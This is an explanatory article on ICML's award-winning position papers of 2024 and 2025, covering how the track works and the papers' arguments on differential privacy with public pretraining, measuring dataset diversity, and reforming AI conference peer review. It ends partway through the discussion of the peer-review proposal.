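# ICML's award-winning position papers of 2024 and 2025

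## The position paper prizes and how winners are chosen

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest annual research conferences on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data. Most ICML papers report a new method or result. Since 2024 the conference has also published position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should believe or do, and it gives prizes to the best of them. Four position papers won top prizes in 2024 and 2025, on privacy, dataset diversity, peer review, and the effect of AI on work.

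Conference papers carry more weight in computer science than in most disciplines. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that conferences such as ICML review full papers, and that researchers often rank these conferences as high as journals or higher. Submissions to ICML grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

### From submission to decision

Authors upload an anonymous paper to OpenReview, a website where conferences run peer review. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The reviewers, who are also researchers, assess the paper and recommend a decision. For 2024, program chairs Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023, *ICML 2024*) then gave authors one week to answer the reviews (the "rebuttal") and set aside another for discussion.

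An area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a group of papers, recruits reviewers, monitors the quality of their reviews, leads the discussion and writes a meta-review that recommends acceptance or rejection. In the main track, senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and the program chairs make the final decisions. In 2026, two track chairs did both jobs for position papers. Position papers also had their own pool of reviewers. ICML barred these reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), but let many main-track reviewers use them for limited purposes.

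### The Position Paper Track

Aaron Hertzmann, a computer graphics researcher, had made the case for such papers in June 2023 in *Computer Science Venues Should Publish Position Papers* (Hertzmann, 2023). He pointed out that blog posts and tweets earn academics little credit, whereas a position paper brings the usual rewards of peer-reviewed publication and other researchers can cite it. His own group had cited several position papers in a rebuttal to reviewers who insisted that its work needed user studies.

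ICML's organisers gave a related reason when they announced the Position Paper Track later that year. Kolter and colleagues wrote that many of the field's most important discussions were taking place outside traditional technical papers. Kiri Wagstaff, the track's first chair, sent out the call in December 2023, six weeks before the deadline. In *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*, Wagstaff (2023) asked for "compelling" perspectives that deserved more exposure. In January, Wagstaff added six review criteria: a clear position, support for it, significance, potential for discussion, good communication, and context in the existing literature.

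ICML has since tightened the rules. For 2025 it required a title that states the position and starts with "Position:", and gave "Stop Research on Psychic Properties of Machine Learning" as a mock example. Authors also had to include an "Alternative Views" section in the main text, answering at least one opposing position that someone might seriously hold. For 2026 ICML added that a position must be non-obvious, falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives, and told reviewers to look for a call to action that makes clear who should do what. In both years the organisers told reviewers that they could recommend a paper without agreeing with it.

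Position papers from the year before rarely stated what would falsify them. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 position papers with public reviews from ICML and from NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. Only one stated outright what observation would undermine its position, though the language model that classified the papers could infer a testable claim in every one. At ICML, 79% of the papers proposed adjusting an existing practice, such as a benchmark, and 11.5% proposed a new direction for the field. A human annotator who had not seen the model's labels agreed with 81% of them. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with how closely a paper tied its argument to concrete material such as a measurement or a dataset. The sample contains all 73 position papers that ICML accepted in 2025 but only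 23 that it rejected, because withdrawn rejections are not public, so it represents the accepted papers better than the rejected ones.

The position paper track is small, with 75 accepted papers in 2024 compared with more than 2,600 in the main track (ICML, 2024), and 73 in 2025 compared with 3,260 (ICML, 2025). Neither fact sheet gives the number of position papers submitted. ICML's general call for 2024 said it expected similar acceptance rates in the two tracks, so the main track's rate of 27.5% would give a rough estimate of 270 position submissions that year. For 2026, Kim and colleagues report 743 position submissions. The ICML (2026) fact sheet lists all 24,661 submissions under the main track, but that total includes the position papers. ICML accepted 26.6% of all submissions that year, but this rate reflects the main track almost entirely because position papers made up only 3% of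 the total.

NeurIPS opened its own position paper track in 2025 and credited ICML's as the inspiration (NeurIPS, 2025). The NeurIPS track was far harder to get into than ICML's. It accepted 40 of the 496 submissions it fully considered, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025).

Acceptance at a venue like this came to matter more in late 2025, when arXiv, the free archive where machine learning researchers commonly post papers before peer review, stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. Papers submitted without proof of acceptance will probably be rejected, according to The Decoder. arXiv's moderators had been struggling with a large number of low-effort submissions, many written with AI, which arXiv described as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media.

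The rule stops authors from posting preprints on arXiv while their papers are under review, which ICML's 2024 call had allowed. One of the 2024 prizewinners, on privacy, had been on arXiv since December 2022, more than a year before ICML accepted it. A paper like that would now probably have to wait, or appear somewhere with fewer readers. Some universities offer a substitute. Stanford authors, for example, can deposit such papers in the Stanford Digital Repository and receive a permanent identifier immediately. Researchers without a repository are left with blog posts, which Hertzmann had complained are poorly rewarded.

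### The awards

In 2024 position papers shared the general Best Paper award with technical papers. Ten papers won it, two of them position papers, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2024 award winners* (2024). A year later ICML had a separate Outstanding Position Paper award. Two papers received it, while six main-track papers became Outstanding Papers, as listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025). The four winning position papers are:

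- *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2024), in which Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind question whether models built on Web-scraped data deserve to be called private.
- *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024), in which Dora Zhao of Stanford University, Jerone Andrews and Alice Xiang of Sony AI, and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos of the Technical University of Munich urge the makers of datasets to define and test the diversity they advertise.
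- *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025), in which Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee of UNIST, a technical university in South Korea, propose that authors rate their reviews and that reviewers earn formal credit.
- *AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), in which Sanchaita Hazra of the University of Utah, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder of the Allen Institute for AI and the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty ask safety researchers to attend to jobs, wages and creative labour.

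Accepted position papers have been much more likely to win a prize than accepted technical papers. In 2024, two of 75 position papers won, compared with eight of more than 2,600 main-track papers, so a position paper was about nine times as likely to win. In 2025, it was about fifteen times as likely. Both 2025 winners were among the 12 position papers that ICML chose for a talk as well as a poster, according to the bibliography database dblp (*42nd ICML 2025*, 2025).

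The only recorded selection procedure for position papers is from 2026. The track chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, asked the track's area chairs for nominations. Each track chair then read and assessed every nominee independently. Their rankings were nearly identical, with the same two papers on top, and after discussion they gave one the award and the other an honourable mention. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) also report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that the chairs admired both papers for addressing an important but neglected issue, presenting clear evidence, treating opposing views carefully, and making practical proposals.

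Main-track papers went through a longer process that year. The program chairs cut 53 candidates to 22. Two members of an 11-researcher committee then read an anonymous copy of each paper, and the whole committee discussed every paper together. Fewer people therefore decided a position prize. The close agreement between its two independent readers is some reassurance that the outcome did not depend on one person's taste. It is not evidence that the winning position is correct, and correctness was not a criterion for the prize.

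The 2026 procedure may not have been used in 2024 or 2025. ICML's 2025 awards page and AIhub's lists for both years give the winners and their abstracts but don't explain who nominated or judged them, and Agarwal and colleagues do not say that the 2026 procedure continues earlier practice.

The 2026 award went to Sarah Ball of LMU Munich and the independent researcher Phil Hackemann for *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. Alignment methods are techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend, for instance by refusing harmful requests. Ball and Hackemann argue that the same techniques can be used to make a model withhold or slant information, so each improvement in alignment also improves a tool for censorship. According to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026), their examples include Chinese companies that filter political content and build datasets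 of questions to refuse, and Elon Musk's public efforts to steer the chatbot Grok through its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The refusal datasets are the better evidence because they put a recognisable alignment technique to political use, whereas rewriting a system prompt takes no alignment research. The honourable mention went to Li Qiwei, Wells Lucas Santo, Sarita Schoenebeck and Eric Gilbert for a paper on deepfakes, synthetic media that imitate real people. According to their abstract on ICML's awards page, they surveyed highly cited work and found that researchers concentrate on detecting fakes and almost entirely ignore sexual images made without the subject's consent. Detection helps viewers who might be deceived but does little for the person depicted, who is harmed even when everyone knows the image is fake.

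### Pretraining, finetuning and differential privacy

The 2024 paper by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini assumes some technical background. Developers usually train large models in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a very large general dataset, often text or images scraped from the Web, to learn broad patterns of language or vision. In finetuning, the same developer or another one trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. For example, a hospital might take a language model that a company had pretrained on Web text and finetune it on patients' notes. Models can memorise individual records, so someone who queries the finetuned model may recover part of a note.

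Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can change what a computation outputs only slightly. Let D be a dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run that produces a model. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

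P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. The term δ (delta) allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. It has to be very small because, if δ were one over the number of people in the dataset, a procedure that picked one person at random and published their whole record would still satisfy the definition.

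The factor e^ε grows fast, from about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. Ignoring δ, if an output has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without a patient's note, adding the note can raise that probability to at most 1.1 in 1,000 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 in 1,000 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is above 100%, so the formula doesn't restrict how much the probability of this output can rise. The same factor limits what an attacker can infer. Someone who is initially 50% sure that the patient is in the dataset can become at most 52% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1, and 99.97% at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn far less.

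Developers usually obtain the guarantee by changing how the model is trained. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each record would shift the model's parameters, shrinks any shift above a fixed limit, adds the shifts together, and adds random noise scaled to that limit. No single record can then move the model far, and the noise hides what influence it has. The noise also reduces accuracy, and a smaller ε requires more of it. Starting with a pretrained model reduces this loss, because the model has less left to learn from the sensitive data. Developers therefore commonly pretrain on public data without any privacy protection, then finetune on the sensitive data under DP. In that case D is only the finetuning dataset, so the guarantee covers the patients whose notes the hospital used but not the people whose words or photographs were in the Web scrape.

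## The 2024 winners: when a model is private and a dataset diverse

Both 2024 winners argue that researchers claim their work has qualities they haven't shown it to have. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini make this argument about privacy, and Zhao and colleagues make it about diversity.

### The appeal of public pretraining

Public pretraining became popular because training with DP alone gave poor results. ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, is a standard test. As of 2024, the best model trained with DP on ImageNet alone classified about 39% of test images correctly, and its privacy guarantee was weak (ε = 8). A model trained on the same photographs without DP reached at least 86.7%, so the error rate with DP was about 4.6 times as high.

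Researchers closed the gap by pretraining on public data. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model on 4 billion Web images and finetuned it on ImageNet with DP. It reached 86.8% accuracy at ε = 1, a much stronger privacy guarantee. Results like this made private learning look nearly solved. Tramèr and colleagues dispute that on three grounds.

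### Web data can be sensitive

Tramèr and colleagues' main objection concerns the people whose data went into pretraining. They imagine a company that finetunes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its customers' chat messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A customer called Peter W. types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes the sentence correctly, adding his fax number, street address and email. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can produce his number, which he once included in a report to the government. The company could truthfully answer that its guarantee covers only the chat messages, but they doubt that this would satisfy him.

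Peter W. published the number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included the log of an online conversation about politics whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it. In another case, a programmer reportedly uploaded a cryptocurrency wallet's key to the code-sharing site GitHub by mistake. The coding assistant Copilot memorised the key, and another user withdrew money from the wallet.

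One defence is that the original publication did the harm and the model only repeats what was already public. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to doxing, where gathering a person's scattered details and posting them where anyone can find them does harm even if every detail was already online. Another defence is that developers should explain DP better. They reply that people already struggle to understand the guarantee when it covers all the data, and that leaving some data unprotected makes it harder still. They worry that leaks from "private" models will make the public lose trust in DP even where it covers everyone's data, as in the US census.

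The authors predict this loss of trust but do not measure how people react to such leaks. Their narrower complaint about labelling doesn't depend on that prediction, and a developer could answer it in one sentence by stating which data the guarantee covers. That statement would not stop the model from outputting Peter W.'s number, so the authors also call for pretraining data that is carefully curated or that people have agreed to share for this purpose.

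### Benchmarks overlap

The second objection is that the usual tests exaggerate how much public data helps. CIFAR-10, a common stand-in for private data, contains small pictures in ten categories, such as cats, horses and aeroplanes. According to Tramèr and colleagues, all ten are also ImageNet categories. A model pretrained on ImageNet can therefore recognise a cat before it has processed any "private" pictures, and finetuning mainly adapts it to low resolution.

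OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on 400 million Web images, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly zero-shot, meaning without any finetuning. Since CLIP never used CIFAR-10's training images, it has perfect privacy with respect to them (ε = 0). A score of 95% on CIFAR-10 after Web pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a new private training method works. The ImageNet result relies on 4 billion "public" images that Google has never released, while any researcher can download ImageNet, the "private" dataset.

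Hospital data may look nothing like this. Tramèr and colleagues cite BASIC-L, a large model that scored only 59.6% zero-shot on PCam, a test of detecting tumours in images of lymph node tissue. Guessing would score about 50%.

### Large models run on other people's computers

The third objection is that DP does not protect the person using the finished model, who may have to send private messages or photographs to a company's server because the model is too big for a phone. Tramèr and colleagues describe a choice between a small model finetuned without DP, which can run on the user's own device but may leak its training data, and a large pretrained model, which can be accurate even with DP but requires users to trust whoever runs it. Computing on encrypted data would avoid this choice, but it was several orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

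This objection has weakened the most over time. MobileBERT, a language model built for phones, had about 25 million parameters, between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the models then used in research on private finetuning. But the authors concede that an image model with 250 million parameters needs only 1 GB of memory, and in the 2024 version of their paper they acknowledge that many capable small models have appeared. The objection still applies to tasks that only the largest models can do.

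### Transfermania or Privacyland

Whether the benchmark objection matters in practice depends on how well public data represents sensitive tasks. Tramèr and colleagues describe one possible world, "Transfermania", where it represents them well enough that a pretrained model needs little or no private finetuning. In another, "Privacyland", sensitive data is so unlike anything on the Web that pretraining barely helps. Results on CIFAR-10 cannot show which world we are in. Even in Transfermania, Web data could be sensitive and large models could still require a server.

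Berrada and colleagues provided early evidence for Transfermania. They pretrained a network on 14 million ordinary photographs and finetuned it with DP on CheXpert, a set of 224,000 chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with a condition above one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The private model reached 89.2% at ε = 8 and 86.3% at ε = 1, compared with 90.0% for the same network finetuned without privacy. On a second X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, the corresponding figures were 79.5%, 76.4% and 81.1%. DP therefore lowered the pretrained network's AUC only slightly. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that the study lacked a private model trained from scratch, so nobody could tell how much the pretraining had contributed.

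Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*. They chose three datasets that they considered far from CLIP's training data: PCam and two collections of satellite images, fMoW (62 categories) and RESISC45 (45 categories). CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 51.2% on PCam, 1.64% on fMoW and 56.3% on RESISC45. They then trained models privately, from scratch and from CLIP's features, and found that the features improved accuracy by up to 67%.

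However, the largest gains came on satellite images. On PCam, the only medical dataset, the improvement was at most 4%. RESISC45 is also not very different from images on the Web, since 56.3% accuracy is about 25 times what guessing would achieve. Only 0.03% of the 2 billion pretraining images were satellite or aerial, but the model may still have had about 600,000 such images to learn from.

Thaker and colleagues also explain mathematically why public features can help. Suppose each private record has d numerical features, but only k combinations of them matter, and the public tasks depend on the same k combinations. A developer can estimate the combinations from public data and then fit a private model to those alone. With n private records, the error from privacy noise then grows roughly as k²/(n²ε²) instead of d²/(n²ε²). With d = 25 and k = 5, the sizes they used in a simulation, that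 term shrinks by a factor of 25. But the total error also includes γ², where γ measures how badly the public data misidentifies the combinations, and more private records cannot remove this error. In Privacyland γ would be large. The theorem assumes that public and private tasks share a structure, and it does not establish whether hospital data meets that assumption.

Tramèr and Kamath returned to the question with new co-authors. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained private models with and without public data on CheXpert and on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs used to grade eye disease in diabetics. These are the best AUCs among their baseline models:

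| Dataset | Public pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | None | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| CheXpert | ImageNet or Web images | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| EyePACS | None | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| EyePACS | ImageNet or Web images | 69.3% | 80.8% |

Public data helped a great deal on EyePACS but only a little on CheXpert. At ε = 3, a carefully tuned CheXpert model trained without public data reached 82.2%, about the same as the best tuned model built on CLIP (82.0%). Berrada and colleagues obtained 89.2%, almost ten points above the best from-scratch baseline at ε = 8, but they used a different network and training recipe, so pretraining may not account for all of the difference.

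The same experiments weaken one of the original arguments. Tramèr and colleagues had used poor zero-shot performance on medical images as a sign of Privacyland, though they allowed that finetuning might make up for it. CLIP's zero-shot AUC on EyePACS was 50.7%, no better than guessing, yet pretraining helped most on this dataset. Their criticism of CIFAR-10 has held up better. Mokhtari and colleagues tried a series of techniques that had raised private accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7%, and several of them had no effect or made results worse on the medical images.

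### Pretraining with differential privacy

A developer can also answer the main objection by applying DP to pretraining. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) did this at Google with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They cited the position paper's warning about models that are private only in their finetuning. They used the same collection of text as for Google's earlier Gemma 2 models, which contains 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). To test for memorisation, they gave the model 50-token passages from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50 tokens. They found no exact or near matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model produced some.

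VaultGemma guarantees ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. If Peter W.'s number appeared on several websites, each appearance would count separately. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and seven copies would weaken the worst-case guarantee to about ε = 14. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that privacy for individual sentences is not enough unless developers first remove the repeats. VaultGemma also partly addresses their outsourcing objection, since a model of its size needs about 4 GB at the rate they assumed. It doesn't address the benchmark objection, because its makers tested it on general knowledge and reasoning.

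The protection made the model much less useful. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the private model scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with DP were also less truthful. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each factual claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, even though OpenAI released it before any of those Wikipedia articles existed. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges, and Gemma 3 benefits from a newer training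 recipe, so DP may not explain the whole gap.

Private finetuning reduced performance less in the same study. The publicly pretrained model GPT-J scored 2.6 points lower on science topics and 6.1 points lower on AI topics when Ramesh and colleagues finetuned it at ε = 8 than when they finetuned it without privacy. On the AI topics, the privately finetuned model scored slightly lower than GPT-J had before any finetuning. The likely reason is that DP makes a fact hard to learn if only a few records contain it. In a separate test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even after 900 repetitions.

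Developers who want useful models therefore still have a strong reason to pretrain on public data. The argument that they should disclose this clearly and not call the whole model private is as good as it was in 2022.

### What a diverse dataset would have to show

A claim of privacy can at least be checked against a formal definition, but diversity has no agreed definition. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers presented as more diverse, drawn from papers at major conferences up to September 2022. They found that the makers used the word for weather, clothing, ethnicity, verbs and much else. Even makers who meant the same thing measured it differently. For example, one dataset with "diverse" weather had nine weather categories and another had three.

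Their remedy is measurement theory, which social scientists use to study constructs, abstract qualities such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly. They treat the collection of a dataset as a measurement and divide the work into stages:

- **Conceptualization** means stating what the construct is. A maker might define diversity as geographic variety, for example, because earlier datasets contained mostly American and European pictures.
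- **Operationalization** means choosing observable indicators and a way to collect them, such as hiring photographers in 63 countries.
- **Reliability** is consistency. Makers can check whether several annotators give an item the same label, or repeat the collection later and see whether the result has the same properties.
- **Validity** is whether the dataset captures the construct as defined. Convergent validity requires agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity requires that the measure be unrelated to things it should have nothing to do with.

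An early dataset of questions about images illustrates a failure of discriminant validity, because the wording of some questions revealed their answers when it should not have. Its makers wanted varied questions, but a model could do well on those beginning "Do you see a ..." by always answering yes, without using the picture.

The 135 datasets did poorly when measured against these stages. Only 52.9% came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data, and 56.3% with details of quality control. For 48.5%, the makers relied on how well a model performed after training on the data. Zhao and colleagues object that this tests the model rather than the dataset's diversity, since the model may improve by exploiting some accidental pattern. The 52.9% figure is weaker support for their complaint about missing definitions, since a maker can explain why diversity matters without defining it, or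 the reverse.

Reliability can also conflict with diversity. If a dataset is meant to capture different people's views on what counts as offensive, high agreement between annotators may mean its makers recruited people who think alike. Zhao and colleagues accept this and recommend agreement scores mainly for tasks with one correct label.

### Segment Anything, step by step

Zhao and colleagues apply their method to Segment Anything, a dataset Meta released in 2023. It contains 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks, each marking the area an object occupies. Meta claimed it was more geographically diverse than earlier datasets.

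To conceptualize diversity, "Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It" separates the claim into parts. It defines geographic diversity as variety in the countries where the photographs were taken and in those countries' wealth. The other parts are variety in the size and shape of objects and in the number of objects per image.

The indicators are a strength of the dataset. Size is the square root of the share of the image that a mask covers, so an object filling 4% of the image scores 0.2. Shape complexity is the share of the smallest convex outline around a mask that the mask leaves empty, so a disc scores 0 and a star that fills 60% of its outline scores 0.4. The number of objects is the number of masks, and wealth comes from the World Bank's income categories. Country is less reliable, because software infers it from place names in the caption, and "Georgia" may be a country or a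 US state. A national label also hides differences within a country.

The case study does not test reliability. The natural check would be to commission a second batch of photographs in the same way and compare the two. Outsiders cannot do this because Meta obtained the images through a third party and did not disclose the photographers' instructions. For the same reason, they cannot tell whether the variety of objects was deliberate or a by-product of collecting 11 million images.

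On convergent validity, the makers compared their masks with those in two established datasets, COCO and Open Images. Shape complexity had a similar distribution, while object size and the number of objects varied more. The makers examined geography less closely. They showed how many images came from each country, but Zhao and colleagues want evidence that the objects themselves look different from region to region. Photographs of international hotel lobbies in 60 countries, for example, would cover many places but show similar objects. The authors leave out discriminant validity here too. One could check whether the number of masks depends on image resolution, which should not affect how many objects a scene contains.

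### Limits, and a test of diversity metrics

The review stops just before the rapid growth of generative AI, so its percentages may not describe the data behind current models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Research communities rarely reward the time spent on documentation, and only 40 of the 135 papers had a dataset as their main contribution. Definitions also go out of date, as the US census's racial categories have. The hardest problem is scale. Zhao and colleagues deny that a bigger dataset is automatically more diverse, but a team assembling billions of web pages cannot curate them as closely as a team commissioning photographs.

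Automatic diversity scores might make the job manageable, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using them to check convergent validity. One such score, the Vendi Score, rises as the items in a dataset become less similar to one another. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026), Sourget, Claßen and colleagues tested several of these scores on altered handwritten digits and on 108,076 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They ranked subsets of each collection by diversity, trained a model on each subset, and compared the rankings with the models' AUCs.

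On the X-rays, scores computed from the images or patient records alone had a rank correlation of at most 0.4 with AUC. Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a dataset with a reference set, did better, but the reference was the test data, which a dataset maker may not have. A score based on the meaning of the radiologists' reports reached 0.8, but there were only five subsets to rank and their scores were identical to two decimal places. On the digits, versions of the Vendi Score that defined similarity differently often gave conflicting results, so a maker could choose the version that makes the dataset look most diverse.

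More variety in the training data could even make a model worse. A radiology resident told Sourget and colleagues that the scanner was the main source of diversity in chest X-rays. The hospital had used two scanners, and each produced about half of the training images, but one produced only 36 of the 306 cases of collapsed lung. A model trained on images from both gave low probabilities of collapsed lung to all three test cases from that scanner, apparently because it had learned to associate the scanner with healthy patients. A model trained only on the other scanner's images did better on these cases. Three cases are very few, though the images of healthy patients showed a similar split between scanners.

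The scores may still measure diversity well despite these results. Sourget and colleagues judged them by model performance, which Zhao and colleagues reject as evidence of diversity. A score could accurately measure variety that doesn't help with the task, and so fail to predict AUC. Dataset makers who promise both diversity and better models therefore need to test each claim separately.

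## The 2025 winner on peer review: authors rate reviews, reviewers earn credit

Conferences rely on peer reviewers to catch unsupported claims, including claims about privacy or diversity. In *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) argue that reviewers at AI conferences are getting worse at this because careless reviewing has no consequences for them and careful reviewing brings little reward. They propose to change both by having authors rate reviews and giving reviewers public credit.

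### Causes a conference can and cannot fix

Most major AI conferences had passed 10,000 submissions by 2025, and submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) grew by 59.8% that year. Kim, Lee and Lee blame the surge on funding that depends on frequent publication, on LLMs that make papers quicker to write, and on researchers who submit unfinished work to get comments on it. Research topics also change so fast that specialists struggle to keep up. They call both problems non-addressable because no review procedure would remove them.

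The paper's evidence that topics change fast is that an average of 17% of ICLR's 20 most common keywords changed each year. Part of that change is noise. "Computer vision" dropped off the list in 2019, 2023 and 2025 and returned in 2022 and 2024, so it probably stayed close to twentieth place.

Growth in submissions may also be easier to address than the winning paper suggests. ICML's 2026 rules target researchers who split one idea across many papers. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, authors must cite and discuss their own related submissions, and ICML may reject all their papers if they don't.

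Kim, Lee and Lee consider two problems addressable, reviewers' negligence and their lack of reward. A bad review hurts the rejected author but has no consequences for the reviewer, and some reviewers skim the paper or let an LLM do the review. Conscientious reviewers get little reward. Ten of 14 major conferences published lists of outstanding reviewers in 2024, but few people see them.

To estimate how many reviewers use LLMs, the authors used a model to count spelling errors in ICLR reviews. The share of reviews without errors rose from 31.4% in 2023 to 37.8% in 2024. However, errors had been falling since 2017, long before ChatGPT, and the authors call this "very soft evidence".

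In an interview for AIhub's *#ICML2025 outstanding position paper* (2025), Jaeho Kim added that the pool of qualified reviewers had not kept pace with submissions. At NeurIPS, the number of reviewers did keep pace, with more than 8,000 for 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 20,518 for 21,575 in 2025, or nearly one per paper in both years. It is less clear whether the reviewers were equally qualified. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs write that recruiting at this scale brings in less experienced people, and that more area chairs than usual were new to the role.

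### Whether decisions have become less consistent

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Kim, Lee and Lee cite these experiments as showing that 16–23% of papers could have been accepted or rejected depending on who reviewed them.

Both ends of that range come from 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. The figure falls to 16.0% if one ignores disagreements where an area chair had marked the decision as borderline. The range leaves out the higher result from 2014, when the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

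Even the 25.9% disagreement rate understates how inconsistent the process is for good papers, because many of the agreements are on papers that both committees rejected. In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

These results show that reviewing is unreliable, but not that it is getting worse. Annual submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, with no obvious change in consistency. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used a statistical model of public review scores to estimate how often a new set of reviewers would have changed ICLR's decisions. The estimates were 20–25%, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025, although submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. The model probably understates disagreement, because with four reviewers per paper it gave 21.9%, compared with a NeurIPS 2021 figure of 26.6% after Huang excluded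 withdrawn papers.

Kim, Lee and Lee anticipated the objection that nobody had shown a decline in review quality. They replied that nobody had shown that quality had been maintained either, and called for large surveys. Reviews could have become shallower without becoming less consistent, since two careless committees may agree. But greater care would not remove all the inconsistency, because conscientious reviewers can disagree about whether an idea is new or important. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

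### Releasing reviews in two parts

The proposal changes the point in the process where authors normally receive their complete reviews:

1. While reviewers read the paper, the conference has an LLM write an extra review. Only the authors see it, and they know that a machine wrote it.
2. The authors receive the first part of each human review, which contains the summary, the strengths and clarifying questions.
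3. They rate that part on whether the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions are constructive and show careful reading. They can also flag a review as machine-written if it resembles the LLM's.
4. The conference locks the ratings and releases the weaknesses and scores.
5. Discussion continues as usual. The area chair can see the ratings for this paper and each reviewer's average across several papers.

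Reviewers with persistently low averages or repeated flags could lose the right to review, or face limits on submitting their own papers.

The average is meant to protect reviewers from spiteful authors. A reviewer who assesses six papers and receives a 4 out of 5 for each has an average of 4.0. If one author had given a retaliatory 1 instead, the average would be 3.5. With only two papers, it would be 2.5. But even a half-point drop could keep a reviewer from winning an award, and averaging cannot correct a bias that most authors share.

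In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues found such a bias at NeurIPS 2022. They asked authors, reviewers and area chairs to rate reviews on a seven-point scale. They then compared pairs of reviews that an author had rated for the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had similar ratings from non-authors. Across 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. At that rate, a reviewer who recommends rejecting five papers out of six would average 0.7 points less than an equally good reviewer who recommends rejecting two out of six.

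Favourable reviews still scored more than a point higher when the questions were narrower. These questions used five-point scales for understanding and constructiveness, which are close to what Kim, Lee and Lee want authors to judge. Releasing the verdict later is a sensible response, as long as authors cannot guess it.

Kim, Lee and Lee ran no trial, so nobody knows how often authors would correctly guess a review's score from its first parts. A single grudging sentence under "strengths" is a strong hint of a low score, and so is a question such as "Why is there no comparison with the standard method?" Researchers could easily test this by showing people only those parts of ICLR's public reviews and asking them to predict the scores.

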